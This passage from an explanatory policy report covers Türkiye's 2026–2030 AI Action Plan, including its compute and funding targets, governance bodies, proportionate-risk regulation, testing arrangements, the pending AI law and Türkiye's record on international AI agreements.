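The ministry's favourite example came from a European research project in which TÜBİTAK engineers had a truck cross the İpsala border gate by itself, steered over a 5G network by AI running in the cloud. According to the ministry, this was a world first.

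Almost none of these figures has a 2021 baseline. Some of the start-ups and degree programmes would surely have appeared without a strategy, because AI grew quickly everywhere in those years.

### The 2026–2030 plan

Civelek expected to extend the strategy by a year, because some of its actions would be unfinished, and to replace it in 2026 or 2027. He already considered much of it "primitive." Instead, the strategy expired on schedule. The government unveiled the new plan on 13 June 2026 and adopted it on 18 August, more than seven months after the old one ended.

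The Ministry of Industry and Technology's *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Action Plan) bears only the name of the ministry's AI directorate. The ministry held workshops with nearly 500 professionals and received more than 2,200 proposals through a public survey. The plan has 16 actions grouped under four axes, down from 119 measures in 2021 and 71 actions in 2024.

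| Axis | Actions |
|---|---|
| Notice (*Fark et*) | AI literacy; training and attracting talent; access to data; legal and ethical framework |
| Use (*İstifade et*) | National computing capacity; "GPUs for everyone"; AI in public bodies; pilot projects in industry |
| Produce (*Üret*) | Growth zones for AI companies; a "funding ladder"; models for particular sectors and for export; robotics |
| Govern (*Yönet*) | Foreign investment; international cooperation; regional capacity, including a joint model for Turkic languages; safety testing and regulatory sandboxes |

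The biggest change is in computing, a minor part of the 2021 strategy. The ministry now wants $10 billion in private investment and data centres with a total capacity of 1 gigawatt. TÜBİTAK told MPs in 2025 that a GPU costs about $50,000. At that price, $10 billion would buy 200,000 GPUs. They would probably use less than half a gigawatt, so either much of the capacity is for ordinary servers or the ministry will need more money.

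Researchers, start-ups and small companies would share 10 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 1,140 GPUs running non-stop. Public capacity would be more than twice TÜBİTAK's current 500 or so GPUs, but tiny compared with that of the commercial data centres.

The ministry also plans to train 10,000 advanced AI specialists and teach 100,000 people to apply AI in their work. Five million citizens are to complete a basic course within two years, 1.5 million of them in the first.

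Two new funds, together worth roughly half a billion dollars, would pay for research and start-ups. The National AI Research Fund would spend at least 10 billion lira on projects, and the ministry wants at least 40% of them to reach a prototype or pilot. Each project would automatically receive computing credits. The AI Growth Fund would use 15 billion lira to help at least 20 start-ups expand. It would invest alongside private investors on equal terms, put money into venture capital funds, and offer loans and guarantees. The ministry hopes to attract two lira of private capital for each public lira.

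### Who will check the new plan?

The top body will be a National AI Board, chaired by the President, which will approve yearly implementation plans, settle disputes between public bodies, direct large investments and publish an annual policy letter. The ministry's AI directorate is the secretariat and will host a Program Office to track the work. The Cyber Security Directorate's unit for public-sector AI will be represented in that office, which should help with the overlap between the two bodies' duties.

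The ministry has also promised a public progress portal showing each action's responsible body, timetable, planned and actual spending, indicators, and green, yellow or red status. If the ministry keeps the portal up to date, MPs could look up the kind of information Sarıgül had to request by letter.

The goals are also easier to check than the bare list of tasks in the 2024–2025 action plan. For the literacy course, the ministry set numerical targets for 6, 12 and 24 months and will test participants before and after.

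The ministry writes in the plan that each action has a clear owner, budget framework and indicators, but it leaves funding to the yearly implementation plans and has yet to draw up the table assigning responsibilities. It will also run the portal meant to let the public judge its work, much as it shared the secretariat of the old Steering Committee.

In his foreword, Kacır expects the plan to create more than 1 trillion lira of economic value, a little over $20 billion. As with the old GDP target, there is a problem with this figure, because he doesn't explain how he would measure it or whether it is a yearly amount. The ministry's summary of its main goals no longer includes targets for share of GDP, jobs or rankings. People trained and dollars invested are easier to count, but a country can meet its goals for both without getting much richer.

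By early December 2026 the plan was less than four months old, and its earliest dated goal, to train 1,000 instructors in the first six months, was not yet due. It is unclear whether the Board has met or the portal has opened. The ministry reserved 2026 and 2027 mainly for setting up institutions, data-sharing pilots and the first public-sector projects, and expects most of the expansion between 2028 and 2030.

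## How does Türkiye approach AI law and international AI governance?

As of December 2026, Türkiye still seems to have no general AI law. The government ordered national rules in 2024, but the plan it adopted in August 2026 still described the law in the future tense. For now, older laws on data protection and online content apply to AI, along with several non-binding guides. Türkiye has joined most of the main international efforts to govern AI, but it had not signed the one binding treaty when officials last reported to parliament.

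### What the government promised

Under its fourth priority, the National AI Strategy 2021–2025 mostly called for studying AI before regulating it. The planned measures included research into how laws and public administration should adapt, work on ethical and legal questions, and regulatory sandboxes. The strategy's ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy and accountability, had no legal force. The sixth priority included a Trustworthy AI Seal to encourage developers to follow reference models, but the plan was only to test the idea.

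The National AI Strategy 2021–2025 aimed for Türkiye to be careful enough to avoid major mistakes and quick enough to benefit from AI. This was a reasonable position in August 2021, when the European Union had only proposed its AI Act. By 2024 the EU had adopted the Act, and *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi 2024-2025 Eylem Planı* shows that the Turkish government's orders had become more specific.

| Action | Lead | Result |
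|---|---|---|
| 4.1: national rules on developing, using and selling AI, in line with international norms | The ministry, the Digital Transformation Office and the Ministry of Trade | In preparation in February 2025; general law still to come in August 2026 |
| 4.4: guide to assessing AI applications legally | Ministry of Justice | Unclear |
| 4.5: framework for assessing AI against the strategy's values and principles | Digital Transformation Office | Unclear |
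| 4.6 and 4.7: tools and guides for auditing AI | TÜBİTAK | Related joint work under way in February 2025 |
| 2.5: guide to rights in AI-generated content, and patent standards | Turkish Patent and Trademark Office | Unclear |
| 6.2: certification of AI risk management | Digital Transformation Office and Turkish Standards Institution | Unclear |
| 6.3: Trustworthy AI Seal | Turkish Standards Institution and TÜBİTAK | No sign of a launch by April 2026 |

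The most important action, 4.1, was therefore late. The Seal was probably late too, judging by the question TMMOB, the engineers' union, asked about it in April 2026.

Other public bodies did publish guidance. According to TBMM, the data protection authority issued recommendations on AI in 2021. In 2024 the Council of Higher Education published an ethics guide on generative AI in research, and the ethics board for public officials set rules for how officials use AI. The Digital Transformation Office had also drafted a circular on trustworthy AI in public bodies and expected it to become official soon. The President closed the Office the following month, and it is unclear whether the circular was issued.

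### The law as it stands

Türkiye's data protection law, Law No. 6698, covers AI systems that process personal data. It gives people the right to object to a harmful result produced solely by automated analysis, such as a loan refusal. But the law dates from 2016, and the ministry now wants clearer rules on explaining automated decisions, training models on personal data and sending data abroad.

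Law No. 5651, the internet law, lets judges block online content. In July 2025 an Ankara court used it against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after Grok had insulted President Erdoğan in replies to users of the social network X. The court blocked particular posts, but Grok itself remained available. The law therefore lets the state act quickly against what a chatbot has already written, but doesn't let it regulate how a company trains or tests the chatbot beforehand.

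Responsibility for injuries caused by AI systems is also unsettled. Tancan, the Office's acting head, showed the parliamentary commission a video of a self-driving Uber car hitting a cyclist. "Who gets the penalty?" asked Ednan Arslan, an MP for İzmir. Tancan replied that this was one of the questions still to be answered. He said the penalty could fall on the inattentive driver or the company that built the software, and he asked what responsibility the car's inspectors would have.

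Members of parliament have proposed laws of their own. A short bill of June 2024, which has not become law, would have required operators to assess the risks of their AI systems and register the high-risk ones, with fines of up to 7% of turnover for prohibited uses. A bill of 26 June 2026 would create a fund to help society adapt to AI and automation. It was still under deliberation according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Social Transformation Adaptation* (2026). The tracker classifies it under taxation, so a levy would presumably finance the fund.

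Only MPs can introduce ordinary bills in Türkiye, so the ministry will need members of the ruling coalition to sponsor whatever it drafts. Drafting had apparently begun by early 2026, when the parliamentary commission wrote that two AI laws were in preparation.

### The commission's case for a law and an agency

Parliament tasked the commission with finding ways to benefit from AI, preparing a legal basis for it and preventing its risks. According to the minutes in TBMM (2025), the commission first met on 28 January 2025 and later devoted a session to AI and law, where the Justice Ministry's head of information technology described AI projects in the courts. By 13 May, members were discussing what to put in their report (TBMM, 2025).

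The report makes 100 recommendations, including a Turkish AI law and a Turkish AI agency. The passages that TMMOB quotes contain three arguments for action. Unfair algorithms could cause a "crisis of justice" that shakes all of society. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) could be used to interfere in elections or stir up unrest. And Türkiye depends on a few foreign companies for chips and software.

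The third argument appeals most to supporters of the National Technology Initiative. Özdemir's (2026) opinion piece in the newspaper Yeni Şafak, *Türkiye's digital independence*, presents the report as a way for the country to avoid becoming a "digital colony". But this argument is the weakest one for an AI law, because requiring a bank to explain its decisions doesn't supply it with Turkish chips.

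TMMOB asks whether general rules on the malicious use of computers would be enough, and what a special law would add. The question is fair for deepfake fraud, since fraud is already a crime. The case for a new law is stronger where nobody intends harm. For example, a hospital that buys a poor diagnostic system commits no fraud, and a general law against misuse wouldn't require it to test the system first.

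The commission wanted the agency partly to keep public bodies from multiplying. TMMOB finds this odd, because the commission's report proposes many other new bodies, including a digital talent office and a national crisis centre that uses AI. TMMOB would prefer one institution with several units, and complains that the commission did not explain what powers the agency would have over ministries.

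The government has so far chosen neither version. Its 2026–2030 plan divides the work among the new National AI Board, an ethics board and existing institutions. This is quicker than founding an agency, but it leaves citizens and companies without a single regulator to turn to.

### "Proportionate risk"

The Ministry of Industry and Technology (Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı) sets out the government's approach in the 2026–2030 plan. The ministry takes account of the EU's method, which places stricter duties on riskier uses of AI.

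| Level | What the developer or user must prepare |
|---|---|
| Low risk | A simple checklist |
| Medium risk | A short algorithmic impact assessment, which analyses a system's likely effects on people in advance |
| High impact | A longer assessment, a public summary of the system's purpose, data and limits (a "model card"), and a detailed technical file for regulators |

The high-impact group covers health, education, employment, social assistance, credit scoring, biometric recognition, policing and the courts, as well as systems that directly affect children and vulnerable groups. This fills the gap the 2021 strategy left on facial recognition and policing.

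The ministry's targets for the first twelve months are narrower. It will publish a guide to the risk levels and apply the full package to every new high-impact system in the public sector. This does not cover systems that the police or hospitals already use, or any used by private banks and employers.

The planned law would be short, setting out principles, powers and responsibilities, and regulators would add the details after consulting companies. This should reassure companies that fear early rules, because parliament could otherwise write duties into law for a technology that changes within months. Another concern is the cost of an impact assessment, which would be minor for a large bank but noticeable for a start-up working on one of TÜBİTAK's small joint projects.

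If the law is short, companies won't know what they have to do until several regulators have written their rules. Predictability for investors is one of the ministry's aims, and achieving it will depend largely on how quickly the regulators write those rules.

Companies also seem to have a better route for complaints than citizens. The ministry's Program Office will collect objections to rules that hold AI back and take them to the National AI Board. Citizens' complaints about AI systems go to the ethics board, which can assess them and pass them on but can't issue orders.

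### Following the EU

Tancan said Türkiye was preparing to align with the EU's AI Act because the EU is its main trading partner. Turkish companies that sell AI products in the EU must comply with the Act regardless. He argued that Turkish exporters would be more competitive if Türkiye had similar rules and could certify products at home.

TMMOB also expects the EU Act to shape Turkish law. It wants the government to study which technical barriers Turkish manufacturers, such as carmakers, will face at the EU's border. It wants Türkiye to check AI products from countries such as the United States and China the way the EU checks products from outside the EU.

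Exports are a good reason to align with the Act, but copying it doesn't by itself make a Turkish certificate valid in Europe, because the EU would also have to recognise the certificate. The ministry seems aware of this, since it plans to start work on mutual recognition or similar cooperation in at least three unnamed export markets by the end of 2027. Alignment would also impose costs on companies that sell only in Türkiye. The checklist for low-risk products is probably the best answer to that problem, provided that regulators don't classify too many products as high-impact.

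### Rights and independent oversight

At the February 2025 hearing, opposition MP Yunus Emre asked the commission to look beyond economics and technology to democracy, human rights and the rule of law. The commission's chair, Fatih Dönmez, agreed and said he planned to devote a session to these subjects.

TMMOB went further, warning that automated decisions in public services could reduce officials' discretion and make it harder for citizens to object. It demanded that a human always have the final say. The ministry's modest reply is that the ethics board will publish a guide on human oversight, which an official could ignore much more easily than a legal right to a human decision.

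TMMOB doubts that AI rules will bring fair results in Türkiye because, in its view, the government and the courts already act unlawfully without AI. It asks who will prevent the state from misusing AI and personal data. The plan gives each sector's regulator the power to inspect and punish. That works for credit scoring, because Türkiye has a banking regulator, but it is unclear who would regulate police use of AI.

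The ministry promises to include independent input from universities or an international organisation in its yearly progress reports. This would help the public judge whether the plan is working, but not whether a particular AI system had treated someone fairly.

TMMOB proposes to become the independent auditor of AI products, with a role in approving data sets and writing the law. Its chambers have technical knowledge that ministries often lack. But TMMOB points out that its members design, build and operate these systems, so it would be inspecting its own members' work. A regulator independent of both the government and the profession would better answer TMMOB's own objection.

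### Who will test AI systems, and for what?

High-impact systems are to go through technical testing before they enter use and again at each major update. The Cyber Security Directorate will coordinate the tests, and the TÜBİTAK AI Institute will develop the methods and tools. The tests will cover security, performance, robustness, bias, explainability, data protection and resistance to cyberattack.

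The ministry describes this as independent evaluation, but the Institute is also building the Turkish language model and develops AI products with companies, so it would eventually have to test a system it had helped make. The Directorate has a similar problem, because it is responsible for promoting AI in the public sector as well as for security. The ministry could solve this by sending such cases to an outside laboratory, but it has not announced a rule that would require this.

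The plan is also poorly suited to the most advanced general models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini. A system counts as high-impact because of where it is used. If a hospital used a general model to help with diagnoses, its system would need testing, but the same model in a general chatbot would not obviously qualify. None of the seven test criteria covers whether a model could evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

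Updates are another difficulty. A hospital may rent a model from a foreign company that changes it every few months, while the hospital's own software stays the same. The ministry would need to decide whether each change counts as a major update, and the hospital would need to know that the model had changed.

The EU Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, as Tancan mentioned to MPs. Türkiye has little direct leverage over the foreign developers of such models, so it might reasonably rely on tests done elsewhere. But it would then need access to the results, and the ministry hasn't explained how Türkiye would get that access.

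The plan also covers false information and deepfakes. The Communications Directorate, the Presidency's media office, is one of the four bodies in charge of the action on safety. Fact-checking organisations are to share technical tools. This may help expose fakes, but it gives a government body a role in deciding what is false.

Sandboxes, first promised in 2021, are promised again for at least five sectors. The ministry's priorities are finance, health, energy, transport and telecommunications. A company would apply through a single website and test its product for a limited time. If the trial succeeded, the product would pass a "graduation gate" towards a licence or a public contract. The target is for at least a quarter of graduates to get a licence or contract within twelve months. The ministry sets no minimum number of graduates, so it could meet the target with only four if one of them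 got a licence or contract.

### The international record

Türkiye has supported most well-known international texts on AI. In the table, "support" means that it adopted, signed or sponsored a text or joined a group, and "contribution" means work that officials say they did.

| Date | Text or body | Support | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | Adopted, as an OECD member | Took part in the May 2024 update |
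| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Adopted, with the other member states | None reported |
| 2022 | Global Partnership on AI | Full member, after applying in 2020 | Led a project on the public sector as a provider of data for AI |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit | Signed | None reported |
| 2024 | United Nations resolutions on AI proposed by the United States and China | Co-sponsored both | None reported |
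| May 2024 | Ministerial statement of the Seoul AI summit | Signed | None reported |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Not signed by February 2025 | Negotiated the text and held a seat on the committee's bureau |

The ministry also joined the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative to make general-purpose AI safer and more transparent.

Signing declarations was easy for Türkiye because they aren't binding, and it avoided choosing between the United States and China by sponsoring both countries' resolutions. Its work on the Council of Europe convention was more substantial, since the Office conducted all the negotiations for Türkiye. However, Tancan did not tell MPs which parts of the text had changed because of Turkish proposals.

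The convention matters more than the other texts because it binds the countries that ratify it. They must keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to challenge violations. It would therefore address some of Emre's and TMMOB's concerns. In February 2025, five months after the convention opened for signature, Tancan said Türkiye would sign it soon.

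Türkiye was not among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024. In the 2026–2030 plan, the ministry promises to keep contributing to a "global AI safety network" but doesn't say which network it means or what it has contributed so far. If Türkiye joined the institutes' network, it might get some of the information about advanced models that its own tests won't provide.

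Türkiye is more ambitious in its work with countries it has close ties to. The Office advised Azerbaijan on its national AI strategy and prepared a training programme on responsible AI for members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. With the Organization of Turkic States, the ministry wants to build a language model that covers the Oghuz, Kipchak and Karluk branches of the Turkic languages. The project would begin with at least two member states. Members would pool their computing power and agree on who owns the model and who may sell it. The ministry wants a first version in use by the end of 2027.

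By the same date, it hopes to sign AI cooperation agreements with at least five countries. It says signatures alone won't count as success, and each partnership should produce a concrete result, such as a joint test procedure or a shared research call.
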